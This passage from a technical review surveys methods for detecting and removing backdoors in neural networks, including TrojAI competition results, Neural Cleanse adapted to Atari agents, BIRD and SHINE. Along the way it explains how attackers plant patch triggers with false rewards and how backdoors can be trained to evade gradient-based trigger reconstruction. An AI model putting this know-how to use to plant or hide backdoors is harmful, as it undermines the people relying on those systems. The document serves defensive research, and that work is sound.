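MMBD-CSO, the best detector in the table, does not reconstruct a trigger that the defender could use for unlearning. It also detected the backdoor in only 20% of trials when a warping trigger worked on one source class. It still found the backdoor in at least 90% of trials when Yang and colleagues tried to evade it by building the trigger from the target class's own features, using pieces of a dog's face.

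CSO needs labelled examples of every class. *CLIP-Inspector* uses about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the network's usual data, but it is designed for a specific kind of image-and-text model. *CSO-LLM* later applied the CSO idea to language models and recovered a three-word trigger much more reliably than the older methods it was compared with.

### What the TrojAI rounds found

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own methods on networks they had trained. TrojAI was more independent because its evaluators built collections of clean and infected networks, kept the test networks hidden and ran the competing teams' detectors on them. Reese and colleagues list results for reconstruction-based teams in 17 rounds, which also covered text, malware and agents.

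The main measure was the probability that a detector gives a random infected network a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing would achieve 0.5. In four image classification rounds from June 2020 to February 2021, the best listed detector achieved between 0.91 and 0.93. In another round in September 2022, the best achieved 0.86.

In August 2020, one team's detector ranked networks better than chance, with a ranking score of 0.71, but its probabilities were too badly overconfident to be usable. Its cross-entropy was 6.19, far worse than the 0.69 it would have got by answering 50% for every network.

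Some teams also had a collection of networks known to be clean or infected, which someone with a single downloaded network lacks. One detector, TopoTrigger, favoured compact patches and produced several candidates for each network. A second classifier, trained on such a collection, then classified the candidates by features such as shape, colour and success. This classifier's accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training networks.

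Reconstruction also worked on object detectors, which mark and name every object in a picture. Finding a trigger is much harder in these networks, because the defender doesn't know which object the trigger affects, where it must appear or which of the network's many candidate boxes will change. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours per network, but the competition allowed ten minutes.

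The TrojAI method ODSCAN cut the scan time to a few hundred seconds. It first picks the most suspicious pairs of object classes. It then tries for a few steps to change all candidate boxes at once and continues only with those that respond most strongly. It also restricts the trigger to a polygon, since an attacker in the physical world is likely to use a patch.

On 594 object detectors, ODSCAN was 94% accurate, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification. Some backdoors are still hard to detect because they react only to a very exact pattern. An approximate reconstruction of such a trigger may succeed only 50% to 70% of the time, and a patch can succeed more than 50% of the time on detectors without a backdoor because of their natural weaknesses. Since these rates overlap, ODSCAN also considers the network's confidence in each changed box.

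The programme's other main approach was to look for statistical anomalies in the weights. This was faster than reconstruction and worked best on small networks when reference networks were available. It lost much of its effectiveness on large networks, whereas reconstruction lost less.

Reese and colleagues describe several limits of trigger reconstruction. It assumes that the trigger is consistent and has a small effect in the feature space. It takes a lot of computation and careful tuning, and it has trouble when one class has several triggers or when a trigger looks like normal content. A technique that worked in one domain often failed in another, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt it.

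An attacker who knows the method can also make it fail. Gradient descent finds a trigger most easily when inputs close to the real trigger help guide the search. One of the programme's own teams trained backdoors that removed this guidance, and gradient-based reconstruction failed to find them even though they were just as effective. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend combining reconstruction with other kinds of detection.

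## Running the class-by-class scan on an agent that acts on images

A policy that plays Breakout takes in an image and chooses one of four actions, just as an image classifier with four classes chooses a label. A defender can therefore run the 2019 scan on it with few changes. Several research groups have tried this, with results ranging from one good reconstruction to repairs that made the agent play worse.

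### Actions in place of classes

For each action $a$, the defender looks for the smallest patch that makes the policy choose $a$ in every situation:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} -\ln \pi\big(a \mid A(s, m, \Delta)\big) \; + \; \lambda \cdot |m|$$

Here $D$ is a set of observations recorded while the agent plays, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy's probability of taking action $a$ given observation $s$. The mask $m$, the pattern $\Delta$, the weight $\lambda$ and the stamping function $A$ are the same as in the classifier search. For Breakout, the scan returns four masks, and the defender compares their sizes.

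The search needs no labels, so the lack of correct actions to use as labels is a problem only during the repair. Kiourti and colleagues had the same problem when they considered another defence that involves retraining. They add that an agent that retrains in its environment may encounter more poisoned observations there.

A defender could use the policy's own actions as labels. The policy would then learn to act on a stamped observation as it did on the same observation without the stamp. This method preserves any mistakes the policy makes in ordinary play, and it works only if the recordings are free of the attacker's trigger.

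Observations that call for the same action, such as "move left", may also look less alike than images of the same class, such as stop signs. Kiourti and colleagues saw this affect activation clustering, a defence that sorts the inputs with the same output into two groups, on the assumption that the poisoned ones will form one of them. In their Breakout agent, the clean observations for the target action already fell into two groups, and the poisoned ones were hidden inside one of these. Neural Cleanse doesn't rely on such groups, but methods that learn the typical features of each class, such as CSO, might have more trouble with agents.

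### Observations recorded from play

The 2019 scan used test images of many different objects, but an agent's consecutive observations in Breakout may differ only in the positions of the ball and the paddle. In tests by Kiourti and colleagues, a normally trained Breakout agent played for an average of 613 steps from a random moment before losing a life. A thousand consecutive observations may therefore cover only two or three lives.

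A patch that works on all thousand observations may fail in positions that the recording doesn't contain. Testing it on held-out observations won't reveal this if the defender picks them at random from the same recording, because each will be nearly identical to one that the search used. It is safer to record many episodes, keep only widely spaced observations and hold out whole episodes for the test.

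The recording also depends on how the agent plays. A good agent follows the ball, so its recordings rarely show the paddle stuck against the left wall while the ball falls on the right. A patch that forces "move left" soon produces those positions. The defender has to stamp the patch on the observations during live play to find out whether it still works there.

Requiring a patch to work in every situation can also be too strict. Forcing the agent to do nothing is harmless while the ball is rising, so an attacker could do as much damage with a trigger that works only when the ball is close to the paddle. Such a trigger would fail on most recorded observations, so the scan would miss it. Kiourti and colleagues list triggers that affect only some inputs as an open problem for classifiers that carries over to agents.

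### Four frames in place of three colours

Atari policies usually receive the last four frames together, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. These four frames take the place of the three colour channels of a photograph, so the index $c$ in the stamping formula now counts frames. The mask has no index $c$, so it covers the same pixels in all four frames.

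The backdoors that Kiourti and colleagues planted reacted to a patch in the newest frame only. A shared mask also stamps the three older frames, but it can leave them nearly unchanged if the background behind the patch stays constant. The pattern has a separate shade for each frame, so it can repaint the corner of the older frames in the shade already there. This fails where the ball passes, because the stamp would erase some of the older frames' content, including information about the ball's direction.

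Using a separate mask for each frame removes the restriction, but mask size then depends on how many frames contain the trigger. A 3-by-3 patch has size 9 in one frame and 36 in all four. The better version depends on how the trigger would reach the agent. Someone who tampers with the agent's input can mark a single frame, whereas a sticker in front of a camera stays in view and soon appears in all four.

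### Actions that the agent already favours

The size comparison assumes that all uninfected classes are about equally hard to reach. This is plausible for a test set with similar numbers of images per class, but an agent may use its actions very unevenly. Suppose a clean Breakout agent moves left in 60% of the recorded observations and fires in 1%. The search for "move left" has to change the agent's choice in 40% of the observations, while the search for "fire" has to change it in 99%. The mask for "move left" may well be smaller even though nobody has planted a backdoor. If the agent chose one action 99% of the time, an empty mask would satisfy the 99% requirement, and that action would look as suspicious as possible.

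Some actions also have the same effect. In the middle of a Breakout rally, firing does nothing, so a policy can split its probability between "fire" and "do nothing" in any proportion without losing points. The search still treats the two actions as separate classes and may need a large mask to switch the policy from one to the other.

The defender can reduce the first problem by running each search only on observations for which the policy would choose an action other than the one being tested. Recording how often the agent normally uses each action also helps. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) collects a similar baseline for a different defence, which measures how far each action's probability drifts from its usual mean and spread in clean play.

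A harder problem is that a good policy must react to very small objects, such as the ball in Breakout, which covers only a few pixels. The scan assumes that no tiny change can push every observation towards an uninfected action, and this is less plausible when a few pixels normally decide what the agent does. A fake ball in a fixed place probably wouldn't produce the same action in every game state, but it might do so in enough of them to keep the masks for uninfected actions small.

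### The outlier test with four actions

Even if the search works perfectly, the defender has only four mask sizes to compare. Suppose that they are 8, 40, 60 and 90. The smallest is a fifth of the next one, and most people who saw these numbers would want to look at that patch. The median is 50, the distances from it are 42, 10, 10 and 40, and the median of these distances is 25. The smallest mask therefore has an anomaly index of

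$$\frac{42}{1.4826 \cdot 25} \approx 1.13,$$

well below the threshold of 2. The mask of 90 lies almost as far from the median as the mask of 8, and with four values that is enough to prevent an alarm, as the earlier calculation for four classes showed.

Replacing the comparison with a fixed size threshold doesn't seem to help much. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes judging triggers by their effect on the agent's reward, but it also tested size alone on five clean and five backdoored policies for the Atari game Qbert. Even with a carefully tuned threshold, size had an F1 score of 0.571, which is lower than the 0.667 from simply flagging all ten policies. The F1 score combines the share of flagged policies that have a backdoor with the share of backdoored policies that are flagged.

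The agent has so few actions that the defender can at least inspect every reconstructed patch by eye. The first test of the scan on an agent worked this way.

### The first test, in 2019

Kiourti and colleagues planted backdoors in agents for Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. Their 3-by-3 patch covered 9 of the 7,056 pixels in a frame. For the backdoors with a target action, tampering with 20,000 of 80 million training observations (0.025%) could be enough, a far smaller share than for the 2019 classifiers. With the patch present, the agents chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time.

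Kiourti and colleagues then ran Neural Cleanse on a Breakout agent with a target action, and it reconstructed a trigger close to the real one. They write that a defender would "arguably claim to have detected the attack trigger by visual inspection". They report no mask sizes or anomaly index for this agent, so the result shows that the search can find a patch trigger in a policy, but not that the outlier test would have detected the backdoor. The result is also more favourable to Neural Cleanse than the paper's abstract, which describes existing defences for classifiers as ineffective for agents.

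One Breakout agent had an untargeted trigger that made it act at random. Neural Cleanse returned a different patch for each of the agent's four actions, and none of them was the real trigger.

This failure matters because the untargeted backdoor did just as much harm as the targeted ones. With the patch on every observation, the agent lost a life after 20 steps on average, compared with 24 and 26 for two agents with a target action and 723 for a normally trained agent. In Breakout, roughly 20 steps pass between hits of the ball, so the agent typically missed one of the first balls.

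### Why the search cannot settle on an untargeted trigger

Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that makes one action nearly certain. An untargeted trigger does the opposite, because it makes every action about equally likely. If it spreads a Breakout agent's choices evenly, each action has a probability of 25%, and the first term of the objective is

$$-\ln \tfrac{1}{4} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

The search requires a 99% success rate, and this term would be about 0.01 if every stamped observation gave the action a probability of 99%. The real trigger is therefore a very poor solution for each of the four actions, and a longer search with the same objective won't change that.

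The probabilities needn't be even for every single observation. Suppose that the trigger favours "left" in some positions and "right" in others, but that each action still has an average probability of 25% over the whole recording. Because the negative logarithm is a convex function, its average is never below its value at the average probability:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} -\ln \pi(a \mid s') \;\ge\; -\ln\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \pi(a \mid s')\right) = \ln 4,$$

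where $s'$ is the observation $s$ with the trigger on it. Unevenness between observations only makes the loss higher. With more actions, the trigger fits even less well. Crazy Climber has nine, which gives a success rate of 11% and a loss of at least $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$.

There is one possible exception, which arises if the defender judges success only by the most probable action. A classifier's answer is its most probable class, but many policies draw their action at random according to the probabilities. Suppose the trigger gives "left" 28% and the other three actions 24% each, in every position. The defender would count 100% success for "left", even though the agent moves left only 28% of the time, and the search might accept the real trigger. This requires the same action to be slightly ahead in almost every position, and nothing in random behaviour makes that likely.

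A defender could change the objective to look for a patch that makes all actions equally probable. But a patch that covers the ball might have a similar effect on a clean agent, so finding one would be weak evidence of a backdoor. This search would also miss triggers that make an agent play badly in other ways, such as always moving away from the ball.

Chen, Guo and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on agents with untargeted backdoors in several Atari games, treating each action as a target class and using the method's usual check for an abnormally small trigger. Detection was poor in every game, as expected from this argument.

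### Later tests with a target action

The argument doesn't apply to backdoors that force a single action, but Neural Cleanse has done badly on those too. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, give the clearest description of how they adapted it. They recorded observations and actions from the agent, treated the actions as target classes and took the smallest reconstructed trigger to be the attacker's. Skipping the outlier test avoids the problem of having few actions, but the method would also report a trigger for a clean agent.

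The F1 score again measured how well the reconstructed trigger overlapped with the real one, with 1 being a perfect match. Neural Cleanse scored 0.27 in Pong, 0.30 in Breakout and 0.22 in Space Invaders.

These scores and the good Breakout reconstruction from 2019 could both be right, although they seem to conflict. If the real trigger covers 9 pixels and the reconstruction covers those 9 plus 43 others, the F1 score is $2 \cdot 9 / (9 + 52) \approx 0.30$. The 43 extra pixels are only 0.6% of the frame, so someone looking at the picture might still recognise the patch in the corner. The two groups also used different agents and may have used different settings.

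Yuan and colleagues also retrained the agents with the reconstructed triggers, using their own method. For comparison, they retrained other copies of the agents in the same poisoned environment with a standard algorithm and no reconstructed trigger. The table shows the average scores.

| Game | Untreated | Retrained with the Neural Cleanse trigger | Retrained without a reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
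| Pong, trigger appearing at times | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Pong, clean | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Breakout, trigger appearing at times | 16.4 | 11.5 | 20.4 |
| Breakout, clean | 22.3 | 12.7 | 21.8 |
| Space Invaders, trigger appearing at times | 108 | 294 | 639 |
| Space Invaders, clean | 685 | 302 | 723 |

In all six rows, the agents retrained with the Neural Cleanse trigger scored lower than those retrained without one. The retraining method may be part of the reason. It keeps the policy close to its old choices on observations that seem to be free of the trigger. If the reconstructed trigger is wrong, the method will treat many observations with the real trigger as clean and preserve the behaviour it should remove. This doesn't explain why the agents also lost so much of their skill in clean games.

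Yuan and colleagues blame the poor match between the reconstructed and real triggers, but their own results suggest that this is not the only cause. In Breakout, the trigger reconstructed by FeatureRE, which searches a network's features, had an overlap of 0.96 with the real one. After retraining with the reconstructed trigger, the agent scored 15.4 when the real trigger appeared, slightly less than with no treatment.

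The setting was also harder than the one Neural Cleanse was designed for. Yuan and colleagues assume the defender has no clean environment, so the recorded observations probably included some with the real trigger. The search took 12 hours on an RTX A6000 graphics card, even though these games have only a few actions to test as targets.

In another Pong test, with an untargeted trigger, the agent retrained using the trigger reconstructed by Neural Cleanse scored 0.21 when the trigger appeared and 0.16 in clean games. The agent retrained without a reconstructed trigger scored 0.41 and 0.56, respectively.

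### The 2026 comparison

Chen and colleagues give the most detailed recent comparison on Atari games in *Plan2Cleanse*. They tested their planning-based defence against Neural Cleanse, BIRD, and Provable Defense, which filters every observation before it reaches the policy. The trigger appeared in 25% of steps in Pong and 20% in Breakout.

| Treatment | Pong, with trigger | Pong, clean | Breakout, with trigger | Breakout, clean |
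|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.00 | 16.25 | 22.93 |
| Neural Cleanse | −0.04 | 0.87 | 6.45 | 8.22 |
| BIRD | 0.96 | 0.96 | 19.90 | 19.90 |
| Provable Defense | 0.97 | 0.97 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.95 | 1.00 | 20.50 | 22.93 |

Chen and colleagues ended each Pong episode at the first point, so an episode scored either 1 or −1. An average of 0.03 means the untreated agent won about 52% of the points when the trigger appeared. After Neural Cleanse it won about 48%, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. The treatment therefore left the backdoor working, though it did little damage to play in clean games, where the agent still won about 93% of the points.

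In Breakout, the treatment cut the agent's clean score by almost two thirds, from 22.93 to 8.22. The trigger had lowered the untreated agent's score by 29%, and it still lowered the treated agent's score by 22%, to 6.45. That low score is therefore mostly due to the treated agent playing worse in general.

The paper's appendix gives the trigger rates, the shortened episodes and the conditions for accepting a trigger, but it doesn't describe how Chen and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse. It doesn't specify which observations the search used, how many actions it scanned, how it chose among the resulting patches or what replaced correct labels in the repair. They also report no reconstructed trigger, mask size or success rate for Neural Cleanse, so the failure could have come from the search, the choice of action or the retraining. The collapse in clean Breakout games suggests the retraining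 was at least part of the problem, since a harmless repair, even with the wrong trigger, should have left the agent's ordinary play mostly intact.

Some details of the comparison are also puzzling. The appendix describes the trigger as a 3-by-3 square, but its result for a 4-by-4 square has the same score and standard deviation as the untreated Pong agent in the comparison. Its score for the 3-by-3 square is −0.07. In both games, BIRD and Provable Defense have exactly the same averages and standard deviations with and without the trigger. Separate sets of games are unlikely to agree so closely, so both columns may report the same measurements.

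Chen and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the published results of SHINE, even with its official code and advice from its first author. Results in this area appear to depend heavily on details that papers leave out, and the Neural Cleanse scores may too.

The comparison is good evidence that applying Neural Cleanse to an Atari agent without careful adaptation can make the agent play worse and leave the backdoor working. The earlier test by Yuan and colleagues also supports this, with a similar drop in performance in clean Breakout games. Neither test shows how well a careful adaptation would work if it used varied clean recordings, a separate mask for each frame and a repair that preserves the agent's skill.

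Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, used Neural Cleanse for a different task: identifying the individual time steps at which a backdoor was active. On backdoors they describe as hard-coded, it scored close to 0.5, no better than guessing. This is unsurprising if "hard-coded" means that an explicit rule switches the agent to its bad behaviour. Such a rule doesn't respond partially to a partly correct patch, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow.

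### Continuous actions

The scan tests each possible action as a target in turn, which is possible for Atari agents because they choose from a short list of buttons. A robot's policy usually outputs numbers, such as a steering angle or the force at each joint, and every number in a range is a possible action. The scan would have infinitely many targets to test, so Yuan and colleagues left Neural Cleanse out of all their tests with continuous actions.

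Dividing each number into a few levels can still leave the defender with too many combinations to scan. The standard simulated humanoid has 17 joint motors, so three levels per motor (backward, still and forward) give $3^{17}$, or about 129 million, combinations. Each search took 14.6 seconds per class on the 2019 face network. At that rate, the scan would take about 60 years.

Scanning one motor at a time would need only 51 searches. This could work in principle, because a trigger that forces all motors to fixed values also forces each one separately. But a motor may often take its forced value in normal play, and the defender would have to decide how close the motor's value must be to a level to count as a success.

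The defender could also reduce the scan to a single search that selects the target values along with the mask and pattern. That search would return only one mask, and the defender would have no masks for other targets to compare it with when judging whether its size is abnormal.

All of these approaches assume that the trigger forces a fixed output. But if a humanoid agent is backdoored to fall over when its opponent stands still, it has to move its joints differently from one moment to the next, so no single action defines the attacker's goal.

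## Recovering a visual trigger from an agent's value estimates and rewards

The class-by-class scan cannot find an untargeted trigger because such a trigger doesn't force one particular action. BIRD, a method from 2023, looks for a patch that makes the agent's value estimate high, then checks whether the return it actually earns is low. A backdoor can produce this mismatch whether it makes the agent act at random or always move left.

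### How false rewards distort the value network

Chen and colleagues based BIRD on the way attackers usually plant these backdoors. During training, the attacker puts the patch on some observations and gives the agent a false reward for the behaviour the attacker wants. The value network learns from the same rewards as the policy, so it learns to predict a high return whenever the patch is present.

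As an invented example, suppose a value network predicts that an agent will score 5 more points from a position in Breakout. If the attacker added 3 false points to the reward during training for reacting to the patch as intended, the network will predict about 8 points from the same position with the patch. In a real game, the agent doesn't receive the 3 false points, and it may also miss the 5 real ones because it plays badly.

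BIRD is meant for a defender who has the policy, its value network and a clean environment, such as a simulator in which the trigger never appears. The defender has the resources to test and fine-tune the agent but not to train a new one, and does not need to know the trigger, the attacker's chosen actions or the false rewards.

### Searching for the patch with the highest estimated value

Let $\Delta$ be a change to the observation, with one number for each pixel. BIRD looks for the change that solves

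$$\max_{\Delta} \; \sum_s \rho(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\Delta)\; Q(s+\Delta,\, a)$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the weight of observation $s$, based on how often the agent encounters it in play. The inner sum is the average estimated value of the actions that the agent would choose after seeing the changed observation. No target action appears in this formula, so one search replaces the four that Neural Cleanse would run on a Breakout agent.

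Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so each entry of $\Delta$ lies between −1 and 1. The change adds to the pixel's value, whereas Neural Cleanse replaces that value.

Maximising the estimate alone tends to produce noise spread over the whole frame, for clean and backdoored agents alike. BIRD therefore adds two penalties:

$$R_1 = \sum_{i,j} |\Delta_{i,j}|, \qquad R_2 = \sum_{i,j} (\Delta_{i+1,j} - \Delta_{i,j})^2 + \sum_{i,j} (\Delta_{i,j+1} - \Delta_{i,j})^2$$

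The first term, $R_1$, penalises size, like the mask size penalty in Neural Cleanse. The second, $R_2$, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours compact patches. For example, nine pixels with a change of 1 have $R_1 = 9$ wherever they are. If they form a 3-by-3 square in the middle of the frame, $R_2$ is 12, because the square's border is 12 pixel edges long. If they are scattered, each pixel has four border edges and $R_2$ is 36.

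The search does not adjust $\Delta$ directly. It draws a random number $p_{i,j}$ for each pixel from a Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, and sets $\Delta_{i,j} = 2p_{i,j} - 1$. This keeps every change within the allowed range, and averaging over many draws gives a less noisy patch. A Beta distribution has two parameters. BIRD fixes the first at $\alpha$ and sets the second to $\alpha + f$, where the search adjusts $f$. The average change to a pixel is then

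$$\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha + f} - 1 = \frac{-f}{2\alpha + f}$$

With $\alpha = 10$, a pixel stays the same on average at $f = 0$, gets brighter by 0.67 at $f = -8$, and gets darker by 0.6 at $f = 30$. A small network $f_\theta(s)$ calculates $f$ from the observation, so in principle the patch can change its shape or position during the game.

The full objective is the average of the estimated value minus the weighted penalties. (The published formula adds the penalties, so their weights must be negative there.) If $F(s, \Delta)$ is this score for one observation and one draw, the search improves $\theta$ by following the gradient

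$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, F(s, \Delta)\; \nabla_\theta \ln B_\theta(p \mid s) \,\big]$$

where $B_\theta(p \mid s)$ is the probability density of the draw. This is REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient method. It tries random changes, scores them and makes the better ones more likely.

The method therefore needs only the output of the value network, not its gradient. Chen and colleagues avoided the gradient because following it could produce an adversarial example that raises the value estimate without affecting what the agent does. This reduces the risk but can't eliminate it, since the search still favours any patch that raises the estimate. The next step catches these cases, because a patch that raises only the value estimate leaves the agent's real score unchanged.

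### The reward-drop test

The defender plays several games without the patch and several with the patch on every observation, and compares the real scores. If $\bar\eta(\pi)$ is the average return without the patch and $\bar\eta(\pi, \Delta)$ the average with it, the test computes

$$\phi = \frac{\bar\eta(\pi, \Delta) - \bar\eta(\pi)}{\eta_{\max}}$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference in return. The defender reports a backdoor if $\phi$ is −0.9 or lower.

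For an example with invented scores, let $\eta_{\max}$ be 400. A backdoored agent scores 390 in normal games and 10 with the reconstructed patch, so $\phi = -380/400 = -0.95$ and the test flags it. A clean agent goes from 390 to 398, giving $\phi = 0.02$. Another clean agent falls from 390 to 190 because the patch sometimes hides the ball. This is a large loss, but the test doesn't flag the agent because $\phi$ is only $-0.5$.

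Chen and colleagues argue that the patch with the highest value estimate should improve a clean agent's play or have little effect, because the agent's value network learned from real rewards. But a value network is accurate only for observations similar to those it trained on, so an unfamiliar patch may produce a high estimate even if it doesn't improve play. The strict threshold allows for such errors.

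The test uses the agent's return instead of mask size because a small patch is poor evidence of a backdoor by itself. Many small changes can disturb a clean agent, and the BIRD search produces only one patch per policy, so there are no others to compare it with. The return measures the harm the attacker wanted, and it has a natural scale that doesn't depend on how many actions the agent has.

The detection threshold of −0.9 is meaningful only once the defender has chosen $\eta_{\max}$. In the simulated contests between two bodies, the return is a winning rate, so the obvious maximum is 100 percentage points. With that value, even the attacker's real trigger would raise no alarm in the game You-Shall-Not-Pass, because it lowers the winning rate only from 52.8% to 16.5%, which gives $\phi = -0.36$. The published detection results make sense only if $\eta_{\max}$ is smaller, perhaps the gap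 in winning rate between a well-trained agent and one that has failed completely.

### Resetting neurons before retraining

Because agents have no correct labels for unlearning, the obvious repair is to add the reconstructed patch to the observations and retrain the agent on real rewards, so that it learns to play well despite the patch. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the agent learned to cope with the reconstructed patch but usually remained vulnerable to the attacker's trigger. Its play in normal games also often got worse.

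The neurons most active in response to the two patches overlapped considerably, even where the patches looked different. BIRD therefore shows the agent the reconstructed patch, sets the weights of the 10 to 30 most active neurons to zero, and then retrains the whole policy.

The defender cannot tell which of these neurons also respond to the attacker's trigger, so the method depends on enough of them responding to it. The method ranks neurons by their activity, whereas Neural Cleanse ranks them by how much the patch raises their activity. It may therefore reset some neurons that the agent needs in ordinary play.

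To protect normal performance, BIRD limits how far the retrained policy can move from the old one on clean observations. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\, \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two policies choose every action with the same probability. Suppose there are two actions and the old policy moves left 90% of the time. A new policy that moves left 80% of the time has a divergence of 0.04, and one that moves left 10% of the time has a divergence of 1.76. Retraining maximises the real return with the patch present while keeping the divergence below a small limit.

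The reset was essential. In Qbert, when the real trigger was present, agents retrained with the reset scored 12,694 and agents retrained without it scored zero. One team of cooperating agents won 90.7% of the time with the reset and 6.7% without it.

### BIRD's results

Chen and colleagues tested BIRD in ten environments against three kinds of attack. They used TrojDRL patches in six Atari games and BACKDOORL's opponent behaviour in three simulated contests. The third attack, MARNet, puts patches in the observations of cooperating agents, in this case teams in the game StarCraft II trained with the QMIX and COMA algorithms.

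The table leaves out Pong and Crazy Climber. It gives average game scores for Atari and winning rates for the rest. All the Atari triggers are untargeted. The trigger columns give results with the attacker's real trigger present throughout play.

| Setting | Clean, before | Clean, after BIRD | Trigger, before | Trigger, after clean retraining | Trigger, after Provable Defense | Trigger, after BIRD |
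|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 320 | 8 | 11 | 140 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 529 | 19 | 21 | 325 | 543 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 13,389 | 150 | 173 | 6,180 | 12,694 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 1,741 | 146 | 159 | 853 | 1,686 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 74.4% | 70.2% | 6.5% | 6.7% | – | 70.9% |
| StarCraft, COMA | 93.0% | 89.2% | 1.3% | 5.3% | – | 90.7% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52.8% | 48.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% | – | 46.7% |
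| Sumo | 28.9% | 27.2% | 11.2% | 12.5% | – | 25.1% |
| Run-to-Goal | 49.7% | 44.2% | 22.5% | 21.5% | – | 43.1% |

BIRD restored most of the lost performance in every setting. It usually lowered scores in clean games only slightly, but the drop reached 13% in Space Invaders. Retraining in the clean environment had almost no effect on the backdoor, just as training on clean images had left the BadNets backdoors in place. Provable Defense helped against the trigger but cut clean scores by about half, for example from 298 to 142 in Breakout.

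The detection test used five backdoored and five clean policies in each setting. Neural Cleanse and Pixel, a newer reconstruction method for classifiers, both did poorly in the Atari and StarCraft settings, and neither could run on the contests with continuous actions.

BIRD had an F1 score of 0.909 in Qbert, which corresponds to finding all five backdoors with one false alarm. It scored 1.0 for the COMA teams but only 0.667 in You-Shall-Not-Pass, a score that flagging all ten policies would also get. In Space Invaders, its scores ranged from 0.833 to 1.0 when the trigger's shape, size and frequency were varied.

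The reward-drop test did much better than patch size, which scored even lower for COMA (0.347) and in You-Shall-Not-Pass (0.263) than in Qbert. The published gap between the two tests is probably too wide. Chen and colleagues present the patch-size scores as the best results of a carefully tuned threshold, but a threshold high enough to flag every policy would have scored better.

### SHINE: finding the trigger in failed games

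BIRD needs a clean environment, which can be hard to obtain. A self-driving car's user, for instance, would need a realistic simulator of roads and traffic that no attacker can reach. SHINE (2024), which shares two authors with BIRD, assumes that the attacker and the defender have access to the same environment. The trigger may appear there at any time, and the defender doesn't know when.

Yuan and colleagues find the trigger in recordings of the agent's own failures. The defender records many episodes, including each one's observations, actions and total reward. SHINE then uses EDGE, an existing method for explaining how agents succeed or fail, to find the time steps that mattered most. EDGE fits a model that predicts the total reward $y$ of an episode as a weighted sum over its steps:

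$$y \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, f_t$$

Here $f_t$ is a number that summarises step $t$ in the context of the whole episode, and $w_t$ is the weight of that step. In a lost game, the steps with the largest weights are probably those at which the agent made its worst mistakes. If a backdoor caused the loss, the trigger should be visible at those steps.

The second stage looks for the part of the picture that caused those mistakes. It covers as many pixels as possible while the policy still chooses the action it originally took. Let $D$ be the selected observations with their actions, and let $m$ be a mask that keeps a pixel where it is 1 and blanks it where it is 0. SHINE solves

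$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathrm{Bern}(\theta)}\Big[\, \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a) \in D} \ln \pi(a \mid s \odot m) \Big] - \lambda R(\theta)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the probability of keeping pixel $j$, and $R$ penalises keeping many pixels. A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, so the search uses a smooth approximation whose values are mostly close to 0 or 1.

SHINE uses the same mask for all the selected steps. The ball also affects what a Breakout agent does, but it moves, so a fixed mask can't isolate it as easily as a patch that stays in the corner. SHINE averages the kept pixels over the selected steps to get the trigger's colours. It discards the result if the patch is too large, for example more than 5% of the frame.

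SHINE extracts a pattern from real observations, whereas Neural Cleanse and BIRD construct one that may not appear in any observation. SHINE's reconstructions were correspondingly accurate, with F1 scores for overlap with the real trigger of at least 0.997 in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, compared with 0.30 or less for Neural Cleanse.

The drawback is that SHINE, which Yuan and colleagues describe as a "postmortem" defence, works only after an attack has happened. In Pong, 20 failed and 180 successful episodes were enough to reconstruct the trigger with an overlap of 0.978. That many failures are easy to accept in a game, but in a car each one could be a crash.

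### How SHINE retrains, and what its guarantee covers

SHINE retrains the agent on real rewards in the environment where it operates, without first testing whether the agent has a backdoor. Before each update, it checks every observation for the reconstructed trigger and treats those without it as clean. It then limits the new policy's KL divergence from the old one, both on the clean observations and on all observations together.

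The first part of the guarantee concerns the poisoned environment. Let $\hat\eta(\pi)$ be the old policy's return there and $\hat\eta(\hat\pi)$ the retrained policy's. The proof uses a known lower bound,

$$\hat\eta(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; M(\hat\pi) = L_\pi(\hat\pi) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \hat\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $L_\pi(\hat\pi)$ estimates the new return from games that the old policy played, and $C$ is a constant. For the old policy itself, the divergence is zero and $M(\pi) = \hat\eta(\pi)$. A policy that maximises $M$ therefore satisfies

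$$\hat\eta(\hat\pi) \ge M(\hat\pi) \ge M(\pi) = \hat\eta(\pi)$$

and cannot do worse than before. This doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone, since a policy that changed nothing would also qualify. The actual algorithm also departs from the proof by limiting the average divergence instead of subtracting the largest one, and by estimating everything from a limited number of games.

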